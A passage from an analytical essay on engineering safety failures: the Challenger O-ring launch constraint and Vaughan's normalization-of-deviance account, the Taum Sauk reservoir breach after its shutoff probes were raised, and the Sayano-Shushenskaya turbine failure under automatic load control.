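Challenger's last flight, 51-L, had no recorded waiver of the launch constraint. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help clear problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, recommended closing the O-ring problem, although his own team was still trying to solve it. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request to close the problem, but staff entered it as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. The readiness review therefore did not list it as an open constraint.

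NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle programme manager in Houston about launch constraints. The Rogers Commission found that the manager, Arnold Aldrich, did not know about this one or its six waivers. Neither did the head of space flight at headquarters or the launch director. Thiokol's witnesses also said they had not known, though the company's letters cited the number of the problem report that contained the constraint.

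Headquarters knew about the erosion. Officials at a top-level review in July 1985 heard an analysis of the failed nozzle seal, and in August, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every known case and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The briefings left out the fact that a manager had formally declared the problem a launch constraint.

Enforcing the constraint might not have saved Challenger, because it applied to the nozzle joint and the joint that failed was a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not constrained the field joint too, since erosion of 0.171 inches on the nozzle seal had discredited a prediction of 0.090 inches that NASA also used for the field joint. He answered that the prediction applied only to an O-ring that sealed, and that the nozzle O-ring had probably never been able to seal. The leak test at 100 pounds had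 missed this, but a test at 200 pounds would catch it. This argument was reasonable for the nozzle joint, and if NASA had accepted it as a solution, it could have lifted the constraint and launched Challenger in compliance with its own rules. Enforcement would have kept the shuttles on the ground if NASA had required the erosion itself to stop.

### Vaughan's explanation

In *System Effects*, Vaughan restates the argument of her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* and compares the Challenger accident with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. She argues that NASA's engineers and managers redefined the risk through a repeated sequence of ordinary decisions.

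1. An anomaly appears, such as erosion that the design did not predict.
2. Engineers analyse it and estimate how bad it could become.
3. A formal review declares it an acceptable risk.
4. The shuttle flies and returns safely.
5. The accepted range becomes the baseline, and engineers compare the next anomaly with that range instead of the original design.

Each step can look sensible to the people taking it. Vaughan explains this by describing the warnings from the O-rings as mixed, weak or routine. They were mixed when a flight without damage followed one with damage, as happened after STS-2. They were weak when the cause seemed unlikely to recur, as when Thiokol linked the damage on 51-C to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. They became routine once damage appeared on most flights, as it had by late 1985.

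Vaughan stresses that people followed the rules. A waiver was a legitimate procedure, and Mulloy was authorised to grant one. Following the rules also made people more confident, because they believed that by completing every required review they had done everything possible for safety. Her theory therefore differs from the usual account, in which managers knowingly risk other people's lives.

Her claim holds for the main sequence of readiness reviews, which took place on schedule and with the required signatures. But Marshall broke a reporting rule when it failed to tell Houston about the constraint, and the waivers are hard to reconcile with the written definition, so Astronomy magazine's summary that NASA followed every prescribed procedure is too broad.

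Vaughan and the Commission also differ over what senior people knew. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and its history. The Commission quotes the chief astronaut, who called the joint "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer, who said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known that the seal had no backup. Both men spoke after the accident, when they had reason to say they had not known, but the documents partly support them. After flight 51-C, an 18-page analysis that mentioned cold weather went to a review at Marshall. By the time it reached the top-level review, it had been cut to one chart that did not mention temperature.

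The Commission blamed this kind of loss mainly on Marshall's managers, who tended to keep problems inside their own centre. Vaughan calls it "structural secrecy" and argues that each level depended on the one below for information, so its review tended to confirm what the lower level had already decided. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Replacing the managers would not help much if the structure had the same effect on their successors. The board that investigated Columbia accordingly proposed an independent technical authority.

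### How much the schedule explains

NASA had promised routine, economical flights. It flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the agency. The readiness review for Challenger took place while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters, where they had found more O-ring erosion.

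The pressure was heavy, but the evidence that it moved this particular limit is weaker. The clearest link is the disputed account of the 1983 waiver. The push to close the O-ring problem in December 1985 seems to have come from a wish to clear old items off a list. The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch of 51-L.

Vaughan gives production pressure a less direct role. NASA did halt flights to repair obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but its schedule and budget left no room for a thorough study of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. In her account, the pressure affected how much proof people demanded before they stopped a launch. Rasmussen's cost gradient would work in much the same way.

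She also criticises the Commission for treating the pressure as NASA's own doing and ignoring the politicians who set its budget and goals. This criticism is somewhat overstated, because the Commission blamed "the nation's reliance on the Shuttle" for a relentless pressure to fly more often in its eighth recommendation, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*.

### Three objections

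Vaughan chose her two NASA cases because both ended in disaster. She also writes that almost every mission had anomalies on many parts. Suppose 100 kinds of anomaly went through the same five steps, and two of those anomalies each destroyed a shuttle. The steps would have preceded 98 harmless outcomes as well as both disasters, so an engineer who saw them under way would have learned little about the danger. Vaughan acknowledges a related problem when she warns that hindsight draws attention to the bad decisions and hides the mistakes that people avoided.

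One reply is that some warnings were written well before the accident. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". But hindsight helped investigators pick that memo out of the files, and the files on harmless anomalies may contain equally frightening ones. A better reply would compare the O-rings with other problems that NASA accepted repeatedly. Without that comparison, Vaughan's theory explains how a group can come to accept a danger but does not show how often acceptance is a mistake.

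The second objection is that a long run of successes is evidence of safety, and people are right to learn from it. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot does not make the next one safer. The comparison is slightly unfair because NASA, unlike a roulette player, did not know its odds, so each safe return was some evidence about them.

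The 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, however. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still be about 38%. At 95% confidence, 24 successes rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. Even this assumes that the flights were alike, but the coldest earlier launch had a joint temperature of 53 °F, against 31 °F for Challenger. Counting safe returns also treats a flight on which the primary O-ring worked the same as one like 51-B, which returned safely only because the secondary O-ring held.

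The third objection is that the original standard may have been too strict. Zero erosion was a prediction about the design, and a seal might lose some rubber and still work. An engineer from another contractor told Mulloy in 1984 that gas routinely reached the O-rings of the Titan rocket, on which the shuttle's joint was based, and that Titan had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure. But he also thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. Engineers should replace a standard that is too strict with one they can justify from an understanding of how the seal works, and the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood this before the accident.

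### Telling learning from normalization

A group that relaxes a limit after good research and a group that has merely got used to danger may both say they learned from experience. An obvious way to tell them apart is by the source of the new margin. Engineers have learned something about the equipment if they derived the margin from tests that went beyond the new limit, under the conditions they expected to meet. On its own, the fact that nothing bad has happened so far mostly shows that the group has not been unlucky.

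The O-rings show why this question alone is not enough, because NASA did have tests. In 1984, Thiokol calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches of erosion, and an O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held pressure in the laboratory, which left a margin of only about 5%. Mulloy later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He got this by comparing a test in which a seal survived the loss of 0.125 inches with the worst erosion yet found in a field joint, 0.053 inches, instead of with the calculated worst case of 0.090 inches.

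The 0.171 inches of O-ring erosion on shuttle flight 51-B exceeded both the prediction and the 0.125 inches tested. In the same year, Thiokol compressed O-ring material between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100 °F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. A seal had well under a second to work at ignition, yet NASA did not set a minimum launch temperature for the joint in response to these results.

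Earlier flights also showed that joint damage was more common in the cold. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63 °F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. (These figures match the damage to field joints alone, and one of the 20 flights lost its boosters at sea before inspection.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been roughly 0.4%. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the damaged flights, which showed no pattern.

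Thiokol's engineers recommended that night against launching below 53 °F. They had taken the number from the coldest previous flight, 51-C, which also had the worst soot leakage. Their limit was therefore also based on a flight that had survived, though they used it to argue for caution. Marshall's managers challenged the limit, and Thiokol's management withdrew it.

NASA responded differently to another problem that year. After a shuttle blew a tyre on landing in Florida in April 1985, the agency suspended landings there until it had made certain improvements. People who are learning should sometimes tighten a limit, and they are more likely to do so if they write down beforehand which result would lead them to. Nobody appears to have done this for the O-rings. A directive in April 1984 called for a formal review of the seals, but the final response came 16 months later, and nine shuttles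 flew in the meantime.

### What changes with an optimizer

Raising an active limit on an optimized unit causes the process to run at the higher value. Nobody at NASA, by contrast, gained anything from deeper O-ring erosion, and the managers' decision to raise the acceptable depth from zero to 0.090 inches did not make the next O-ring erode further.

This weakens any argument that a higher limit is safe because past exceedances did no harm. Suppose upsets on the invented furnace push its temperature to 567 °C for ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year. After a year without harm, staff conclude that 567 °C is safe and make it the operator limit. The optimizer then holds the furnace there continuously, and within three days the tubes have spent as long at that temperature as in the whole previous year. Slow stretching of the steel depends on the total time at that temperature, so a harmless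 year of short peaks is weak evidence that the furnace can run there continuously.

The first of Vaughan's steps may also be missing. At NASA, each cycle began with unexpected damage, which at least forced engineers to examine it. On an optimized unit, the cycle can begin while the equipment is running exactly as intended, when someone sees from a shadow price how much another few degrees would earn.

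NASA also had to decide whether to fly before every launch, and it could take the recovered boosters apart between flights. A new limit in a controller, by contrast, stays in force until someone changes it, and the furnace tubes may not be inspected until the next long shutdown. To show normalization of deviance on such a unit, an engineer would need evidence, beyond a history of rising limits, that staff had once treated the higher limit as a deviation and then used the lack of harm as their reason for raising it further.

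## Taum Sauk, 2005: shutoff probes raised above the lowest point of the reservoir wall

Early on 14 December 2005, an electric pump overfilled a reservoir on top of a mountain in Missouri. Water poured over the wall and washed away a section of the embankment about 720 feet (220 metres) wide. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, and the flood injured a family and devastated much of a state park.

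The Taum Sauk plant had a backup system to stop its pumps before the reservoir overflowed. Somebody had raised the system's two shutoff probes by nearly a foot and a half, so both hung above the lowest part of the wall. Nobody recorded who did this or when. The plant's owner, AmerenUE, kept better records of other changes in the reservoir's last year, including one two months before the breach, when its staff tightened a limit.

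### How the plant worked

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant. At night, when demand is low, two machines pump water from a lower reservoir to an upper one about 800 feet above it. When demand rises, the water runs back down through the same machines and generates up to 450 megawatts. Load dispatchers in St Louis decided when to pump and generate. Operators at Bagnell Dam, another AmerenUE plant, started and stopped the machines remotely.

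The upper reservoir was a ring of rock 6,562 feet around, faced with concrete and topped by a concrete wall 10 feet high and 1 foot thick. It had no spillway, so stopping the pumps in time was the only protection against an overflow. Paul C. Rizzo Associates' *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis*, which AmerenUE commissioned after the breach, presumes that the designers left out a spillway because only rain and the pumps could add water.

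When the reservoir was full, water stood 6 to 8 feet deep against the thin wall. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) calls this unprecedented for a dam of its type. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates such dams, had appointed the three engineers to find the technical causes of the breach. They compare Taum Sauk with Cabin Creek in Colorado, built at about the same time, where the highest operating level was 6 feet below the top of the rock. Pumps once overfilled that reservoir too, but its dam survived.

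AmerenUE replaced all the level instruments at Taum Sauk in the autumn of 2004, when it installed a plastic liner to reduce leaks. The new system had two layers:

- Normal control used three pressure sensors near the bottom of the reservoir. Deeper water presses harder, so a computer could work out the water level from the pressure. It averaged the three readings and stopped one pump at 1592 feet above sea level and the other at 1596. If either was still running at 1596.5, it stopped both. (Hendron and colleagues give 1594 for the first pump.)
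- The backup used two metal probes, named Hi and Hi-Hi, that hung near the top of the wall. Water that touched a probe completed an electrical circuit, and the plant made an emergency stop.

The layers measured the water in different ways, so an error in the pressure sensors would not affect the probes. Water was never supposed to reach the probes in normal operation.

### One foot of room

The designers had put the top of the wall at 1599 feet, three feet above the normal full level of 1596. But the rock settled over the years, and the wall sank unevenly with it. AmerenUE surveyed the wall in November 2004 and found the lowest panel at 1596.99 feet. The gap had shrunk from three feet to about one without anybody changing a limit. On the invented furnace, the equivalent would be tubes that weaken with age while the temperature limit stays at 560 °C.

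That one foot had to accommodate waves, the water the pumps added before they stopped, the backup probes, and the error of the pressure sensors. The manufacturer's representative put that error at up to 0.58 feet either way.

In November 2004, AmerenUE set the Hi probe at 1596.0 feet and the Hi-Hi probe at 1596.2 feet. Normal control let the second pump run until the water reached 1596 feet, so a reservoir filled as planned would touch the Hi probe, and a small wave could touch both. Any resulting emergency stop would be a nuisance trip, since the reservoir was not about to overflow.

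AmerenUE could have made room for the backup by lowering the full level instead of raising the probes, but a lower level stores less energy. Near the top, the reservoir covered 55 acres. A foot of water over that area, falling about 850 feet through machines that are 90% efficient, yields roughly 43 megawatt-hours, or six minutes of the plant's full output. Suppose this energy sells for $60 a megawatt-hour by day, and pumping the water back up takes 60 megawatt-hours at a night price of $25. The energy from the top foot would then sell for $2,580 and the pumping would cost $1,500, a gain of $1,080 per cycle. With one cycle a day, each foot added to the level limit would be worth about $394,000 a year, which is the limit's shadow price.

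These prices are invented, but the physical quantities are close to the real ones. The top foot held about 1.3% of the reservoir's water, so AmerenUE was risking the dam for a small share of the plant's output.

The new controls also removed a much larger margin. Before the liner was installed, the second pump stopped at 1596 feet in summer but at 1589 in winter, when a final stop at 1590 applied to both pumps. From January to March 2005, the new instruments showed the full reservoir at close to 1596. The winter limit had risen by seven feet, about five times as far as the probes. Under the old winter settings, the pumps would have stopped on 14 December at a displayed level no higher than 1590. The display was reading about four feet too low by then, so the true level would have been about 1594, three feet below the lowest part of the wall.

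One plausible reason for the change is that the plant had become busier in winter.

### From reserve plant to daily business

In 1999 AmerenUE fitted new turbine wheels, which raised each machine's maximum pumping flow from 2,450 to 3,000 cubic feet per second. The company then used the plant more extensively, according to Hendron and colleagues. Associated Press reporters interviewed current and former employees and learned that the plant, built as a backup source, was running every day, often to sell power on the open market (*Ameren's bonus rules favored operation over safety*, Southeast Missourian). Dispatchers in St Louis ran it based on economics and the regional grid operator's requirements. If the plant stopped unexpectedly while generating, the company could fall short of the output it had committed to the market.

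In May 2000, more than four years before anyone installed the probes, a manager warned about requests to run the plant beyond prudent limits, so the pressure did not begin with the probes.

The company also tied bonuses to availability, the share of time a plant is ready to run. Such bonuses reward managers for avoiding trips and postponing repairs that would take the plant out of service. They give managers much less reason to keep the water high, because a plant with its reservoir two feet below full is still available.

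The stronger pumps also increased the force of the water on anything in its path. That force rises roughly with the square of the water's speed, so 22% more flow through the same opening produces about 50% more force. The pipes that held the pressure sensors were about 125 feet from that opening.

### How the backup stopped working

The table gives elevations in feet. For comparison, the lowest part of the wall was at 1596.99.

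| Date | Second pump's automatic stop | Hi probe | Hi-Hi probe | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2004 | 1596 in summer, 1589 in winter | Float switch instead | Float switch instead | |
| November 2004 | 1596 | 1596.0 | 1596.2 | Either probe can stop the pumps |
| December 2004 | 1596 | 1596.7 on the drawing | 1596.9 on the drawing | Both probes must be wet for 60 seconds |
| 16 September 2005 | 1596 | Unknown | Unknown | A programming error cuts one pump off from the probes |
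| 27–30 September 2005 | 1596 | 1597.4, as staff found it | 1597.7, as staff found it | Staff remove one pressure sensor from the average and add 0.4 feet to the reading |
| 7 October 2005 | 1594 | 1597.4 | 1597.7 | Staff lower the automatic stops |

The probes may never have been set at the heights shown on the December drawing. AmerenUE's vice president of power operations pointed out after the breach that each probe's cable had only two tape marks. The marks were 18 inches apart, about the distance between the original and final positions, and neither matched the heights on the drawing. Somebody may therefore have raised the probes in one move at any time between November 2004 and the end of September 2005.

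Staff also disabled the probes completely for one night. Unlike the other changes, this was a simple bypass.

The 60-second delay was a response to false trips that staff attributed to waves. A delay was sensible because a wave would touch a probe for only a few seconds, but ten seconds would probably have been enough, and nobody documented why it had to be 60. One pump raised a nearly full reservoir by about 0.8 inches a minute and two pumps by about 1.6, so a full minute's delay used up some of the small remaining margin.

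The rule that both upper probes must be wet came from a rule for two probes near the bottom of the reservoir. The lower pair stopped the machines if the water fell too low during generation, and false trips led somebody to require both to signal low water. The same requirement was then extended to the upper pair. People at the plant could only guess why, telling investigators that it might have been to keep the control processes "consistent".

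Requiring both probes to detect high water before the pumps stop reduces false trips. Suppose each probe independently misses high water 1% of the time and gives a false signal on 1% of nights. If either probe can stop the pumps, the backup misses high water 0.01% of the time and stops the pumps falsely on about 2% of nights. If both must agree, it misses high water about 2% of the time and stops the pumps falsely on 0.01% of nights. With a third probe, and any two of the three able to stop the pumps, both rates would be about 0.03%. The plant could therefore have reduced false trips without relying on every probe to work.

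The backup was also less separate from normal control than it looked, because its signals went through the same programmable controllers. A mistake in their software could disable it. On 16 September 2005, a programmer left two letters out of a variable name, and one machine stopped responding to any of the probes. This made no difference on the night of the breach, because that machine had already shut down, but nobody had noticed the error in three months.

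Only the Hi-Hi probe could raise an alarm, and the system did not log when water touched the Hi probe alone. Hendron and colleagues note that this reverses the usual practice, in which one sensor gives a warning and another stops the equipment if the trend continues. Operators at Bagnell Dam therefore could not learn from the probes that the water was getting close.

The next table shows which change mattered most. It gives the level at which the backup would have signalled a stop with one pump running, ignoring water that spills over the low part of the wall.

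| Probe heights | Rule | Level at the stop signal | Compared with the lowest part of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1596.0 and 1596.2 | Either probe | 1596.00 | 12 inches below |
| 1596.0 and 1596.2 | Both for 60 seconds | 1596.27 | 9 inches below |
| 1596.7 and 1596.9 | Both for 60 seconds | 1596.97 | A quarter of an inch below |
| 1597.4 and 1597.67 | Either probe | 1597.40 | 5 inches above |
| 1597.4 and 1597.67 | Both for 60 seconds | 1597.74 | 9 inches above |

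If the probes had stayed at their original heights, the backup would have stopped the pump with the water nine inches below the lowest panel, even under the weakened rule. At the heights on the drawing, it had almost no margin with one pump running and none with two. Restoring the either-probe rule at the final heights would have reduced the overflow but not prevented it.

### Three months of warnings

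AmerenUE had decided not to bolt the sensor pipes to the concrete, to avoid piercing the new liner. Plastic plates held the pipes to two steel cables, which were anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. When the pumps ran, the current pushed the pipes sideways. Their upper ends could not move, so as the pipes bowed, their lower ends rose and lifted the pressure sensors. A sensor that rises by a foot has a foot less water above it, so the computer calculates a water level that is a foot too low.

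On 25 September 2005, the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. The waves cut gullies up to a foot deep at its base, which the company filled with 79 tons of gravel. The probes gave no signal. Two days later, when the display showed a level of 1596, two employees climbed on their vehicle to look over the wall and found the calm water within four inches of the top. They removed one sensor from the average because its reading differed from the other two, and added 0.4 feet to the displayed level.

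In early October, staff found that the pipes had bowed sideways by about three feet. On 7 October, they lowered the second pump's automatic stop from 1596 to 1594, in the words of one e-mail, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". They also started checking the true level against a painted gauge, but only once a week.

Lowering the stop by two feet gave lasting protection only if the pipes stayed where they were, and nothing was holding them there. The cut looked generous at the time because the correction on 27 September had been only 0.4 feet, but the error grows much faster than the bow in the pipes. Over a 100-foot length of pipe, a bow of 5 feet lifts the sensors by 0.44 feet, and a bow of 15 feet lifts them by 3.63 feet, about eight times as much.

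AmerenUE finished designing a stiffer mounting on 25 October. Installing it required a diver and a period of low water, and in its last schedule the company postponed the work until the spring of 2006.

Another gauge, which measured pressure in the pipe that carries water to the power station, could have revealed the error. At 5:50 on the morning of 13 December, it showed a level of 1595.88 feet when the reservoir sensors showed 1591.68. Staff had some reason to distrust this gauge, because it was less precise and had differed from the sensors by several feet in the warm months. But the two had matched closely the previous winter, so a gap of 4.2 feet in December deserved an explanation. If the operators had pumped to a displayed 1593.7 that morning, as they did a day later, water would probably have gone over the wall then.

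At about 23:20 that night, with both pumps running, the displayed level fell by a foot and a half within a minute. It took about twenty minutes to rise from 1549 to 1550 feet, though the water should have risen about three feet in that time. The control system recorded these figures but had no alarm for an implausible rate of rise. When Hendron and colleagues later asked the operators and dispatchers whether they had ever seen anything unusual on their water-level graphs, all but one said no.

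The first pump stopped automatically at 4:39, when the display read 1591.6 feet. The dispatchers told the operator at Bagnell Dam to stop the second pump just before it reached its automatic stop, and he did so at 5:15, when the display read 1593.7 feet. They were treating the tightened limit as the night's target, as an optimizer would. The water was actually near 1597.6 feet, high enough to wet the Hi probe but not the Hi-Hi probe, so the backup did nothing. Both probes worked in every test after the breach.

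### Why somebody raised the probes

Hendron and colleagues received no documents or interview answers about when or why the probes were raised. They call the question interesting but irrelevant to the physical cause of the breach, which is fair for engineers asked to explain why a dam failed.

The best written evidence suggests that the probes were raised to avoid nuisance trips. In an e-mail of 7 October 2005, the writer said "we chose the levels so that normal wave action wouldn't cause nuisance trips" and offered to lower the probes again. The sentence begins with "I think", but the e-mail dates from two months before the breach, when the writer had no disaster to explain away. The 60-second delay was also meant to prevent nuisance trips.

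The same e-mail suggests the writer did not realise how high the probes were. They hung seven and four inches below the top of the wall beside them, and the writer reasoned that water four inches below the wall on 27 September should have reached the lower one, the Hi probe. But the wall beside the probes stood at about 1598 feet, a foot higher than the panel where staff had checked the water, so the water had been about nine inches below the Hi probe. Someone who measured down from the nearest wall could honestly have believed the probes were below the rim. AmerenUE already had the survey that would have corrected this belief.

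The Missouri State Highway Patrol's investigation seems to support a different motive. According to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007), the patrol reported that employees raised the probes to fill the reservoir to a high level and generate as much electricity as possible. The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* gives a similar account, but both stories drew on the Associated Press, so they do not corroborate each other. A Southeast Missourian (2007) article that month also reported that several e-mails and interviews in the patrol's report described pressure to keep the basin as full as possible.

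Wiedemann's *Report of Investigation* (2005) records that patrol officers interviewed a plant supervisor six days after the breach. Dochterman's *Report of Investigation* records that they interviewed another employee in January at an Ameren training centre, with a security investigations coordinator in the room. That setting may not have encouraged candour about the employer. The investigation lasted 18 months and found no evidence of a crime. The Southeast Missourian's *Regulators reopen Taum Sauk investigation* reports that Missouri's attorney general decided against criminal charges because the patrol had identified no suspects.

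Raising the probes allowed the company to keep using the top foot of the reservoir. With the probes at 1596.0 and 1596.2 feet, it had been difficult to fill the reservoir to 1596 without a trip, so preventing nuisance trips and keeping the reservoir full were largely the same aim. The claim that raising the probes produced more electricity is doubtful if taken literally, because the pressure sensors controlled when the pumps stopped, and their setting stayed at 1596 feet. While those sensors worked, raising the probes did not let anybody fill the reservoir above its normal level.

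Company witnesses told Missouri's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, that the energy at stake in that foot was insignificant, which is believable at a share of 1.3% per foot. But the plant's superintendent called a lower level unpopular. Both statements may be true, because people can resist losing even a little output if they have to explain the loss every morning.

Once the staff feared an overflow in October, they gave up two feet of water, worth about $2,160 a cycle at the invented prices. This counts against the idea that they put output above everything else. Normalization of deviance also fits this case poorly, because the staff responded to the September overtopping by tightening a limit. Most likely, the staff raised the probes because waves caused the trips and the wish for a full reservoir discouraged them from lowering the water instead.

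The evidence of an economic motive is stronger for the delayed repair. The Associated Press's interviews and documents indicated that managers had put off critical repairs for months and were always aware that a shutdown, or even reduced output, would cut profits. Repairing the mounting required low water, so it would have reduced output far more than stopping the pumps at a lower level. Even so, a diver might have been hard to book at short notice, and if managers believed that the October change had made the reservoir safe, they would have seen no emergency.

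### Who could change what

The traders who sold the plant's output and the dispatchers who ordered the pumps to run had no direct control over the probes. The operators at Bagnell Dam could select the limits for normal pumping from menus on their screens, but they could not see how high the probes hung.

Only selected people had the special access needed to change the control software, but nobody else had to approve or test their changes. Whoever made a change decided how much to test it and whether to document it. General practice for changing trip points is much stricter, but at Taum Sauk one person could weaken the backup with a few lines of code. Changing the height of a probe required only access to the cabinet on the dam and tape for the cable.

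AmerenUE's engineers and managers decided how to mount the sensors and when to repair them. Contractors also worked for the company, and Hendron and colleagues interviewed some of them as well as its staff. With the work divided this way, each person could easily assume that another safeguard was sound. Staff who lowered the automatic stop in October could assume that the probes would catch any remaining error, and a programmer who added a delay to the probes could assume that the pressure sensors would.

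FERC could have intervened, but AmerenUE did not tell it about the September overtopping, the gravel repairs, the bowed pipes or the changes to the software. The regulator's investigators found all of this out after the breach. The Rogers Commission had found a similar gap in reporting at NASA.

### The penalty and the new reservoir

In October 2006, FERC approved a settlement in which AmerenUE agreed to pay $15 million, including a $10 million civil penalty. At the invented prices, that equals about 38 years of profit from the top foot of water. The company also had to rebuild the reservoir and compensate the state.

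The Public Service Commission had closed its own inquiry before the patrol's report came out, and it opened another in the summer of 2007 to find out who had moved the probes. The commission's staff concluded the second inquiry with a report of proposed findings, not a ruling by the commissioners. The staff blamed AmerenUE's management and recommended that one official oversee safety at all the company's power plants, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC*. An employee had removed the probes on the day of the breach, but the commission's chairman said the investigation indicated that managers had not intentionally tampered with evidence.

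AmerenUE rebuilt the upper reservoir in concrete, with redundant instruments to measure the water level, and put it back into service in 2010. The new dam also has an overflow section that safely releases excess water if a pump fails to stop.

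## Sayano-Shushenskaya, 2009: automatic load control on a turbine vibrating beyond its limit

On the morning of 17 August 2009, a turbine at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia broke loose from its mounting. Water from behind the dam flooded the turbine hall, and 75 people died. One of the turbine's bearings had been vibrating by 840 microns (0.84 mm), against a limit of 160. Staff had kept running the turbine above this limit without changing it, whereas at Taum Sauk someone had raised the probes. The automatic controller set the turbine's load without factoring in vibration.

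### A gap in the middle of the load range

The plant had ten turbines, each driving a generator rated at 640 megawatts. Engineers tested the turbines at full scale in the late 1980s and divided their load range into four zones (Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev, 2021, *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant*). The zone boundaries depend on the height of the water above the turbine, which was 212 metres on the day of the accident.

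| Zone | Load on one turbine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–265 MW | Allowed, but inefficient |
| II | 265–570 MW | Not recommended |
| III | 570–640 MW | Recommended |
| IV | Above 640 MW | Forbidden |

In zone II, the water swirls into a vortex that shakes the whole machine. In Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), Don Erpenbeck, an engineer at the consultancy Stantec, compares the shaking to an earthquake. Operators try to cross such a zone quickly and seldom, but a turbine must pass through zone II to produce more than 265 megawatts.

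### How Unit 2 came to lead

Some power plants on a grid must continually adjust their output to match demand, or the grid's frequency drifts. In this part of Siberia, the Bratsk plant normally handled 80% of this adjustment and Sayano-Shushenskaya 20%, according to JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the official findings. When a fire at Bratsk cut its link to the regional dispatch centre, the dispatcher ordered Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over Bratsk's share.

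A joint load controller at the plant divided the dispatch centre's requested load among six turbines. Three others ran at steady load and one was under repair. Operators had previously set each turbine's load by hand. Frank Hamill, an engineer at the construction company Bechtel, wrote in International Water Power & Dam Construction in 2010 that the plants' owner had pressed for steadier frequency since 2002, and that the new controller could change loads by 30 megawatts a second.

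Unit 2 became the lead turbine, which took the largest swings in load, because it was considered the most reliable after repairs between January and March. But staff had taken it out of service in early August because of its vibration and were holding it in reserve, according to Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster*. *Reflections on Russian Accident on August 17th 2009* (Kolesnikov, 2009) is a set of slides from that October in which an engineer who surveys power plants for insurers summarised the official report. The slides list no criteria for choosing the lead turbine or for how long it should lead. The turbine's manufacturer had not approved the controller's algorithm.

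The sources disagree about whether the dispatchers started Unit 2 because of the fire. Power Magazine puts the fire alarm at 8:31 pm and the start of Unit 2 at 11:14 pm. Erpenbeck puts the fire about eight hours before the accident, or shortly after midnight. The later time fits the logs better, since they show Unit 2 running at steady load before it began regulating early on 17 August. A time zone mix-up could explain the difference, since 8:31 pm in Moscow was 12:31 am at the plant. In that case, Unit 2 was already running when the fire broke out, and the dispatchers only switched it from steady load to regulating.

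### How often it crossed the zone

The counts of zone crossings look inconsistent, but they cover different periods.

| Turbine and period | Entries or crossings | Time in zone II | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2, one hour of the last night | 4 | Not given | Engineering New Zealand |
| Unit 2, the hours before the accident | About 6 | Not given | Kolesnikov, Hamill |
| Unit 2, all of 2009 | 232 | 46 minutes | Kolesnikov |
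| Unit 4, all of 2009 | 490 | 98 minutes | Kolesnikov |

The yearly figures for both turbines average about 12 seconds per entry. Zone II is 305 megawatts wide, so at 30 megawatts a second a turbine would need about 10 seconds to cross it. Most entries were therefore probably quick crossings, as the engineers intended. The last entry differed at least in that, at 8:13 am, the controller had set Unit 2's load inside the zone to meet demand, and the operations staff "did not object", according to Power Magazine. The turbine was producing 475 megawatts when it failed.

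### The vibration record and the monitor

When Unit 2 returned from repair in March, its vibration was 93% of the limit, or about 149 microns. Kolesnikov gives 38% as the proper level after maintenance, or about 61 microns. The turbine therefore began the year's service with almost none of the margin that the repair should have restored.

Power Magazine reports that the vibration rose fourfold between 21 April and the accident. It ended at 840 microns, so it must have started near 210, which means the turbine was already over its 160-micron limit in April. This agrees with Kolesnikov's view that staff should have shut it down in April or May. He puts the vibration at 3.75 times the limit (600 microns) 13 minutes before the accident and 5.25 times (840 microns) at the end. At the same moment, the next-worst turbine was at 200 microns, so it was also over the limit if the same one applied to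 it.

There are three accounts of the vibration monitor fitted to Unit 2 in 2009:

- Kolesnikov describes it as out of service.
- Power Magazine describes it as working, but nobody had formally accepted it for continuous use, so staff were not allowed to rely on its data.
- Erpenbeck writes that operators turned off vibration alarms that kept sounding.

The first two could describe the same situation, because a plant may list an instrument as out of service until somebody signs for it, even while it is recording. The third is harder to check because Erpenbeck gives no specific source for it. In any case, the turbine had no automatic trip for high vibration. Kolesnikov writes that the load controller also did not account for each turbine's vibration in zone II, its physical condition or its individual power limits.

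### How the cover came off

Eighty steel bolts, each 8 cm thick, fastened the cover over the turbine. Vibration can start a crack in a bolt at a load far below the bolt's strength, and each further cycle lengthens it. When too little intact metal remains, the bolt snaps and the neighbouring bolts have to carry its load.

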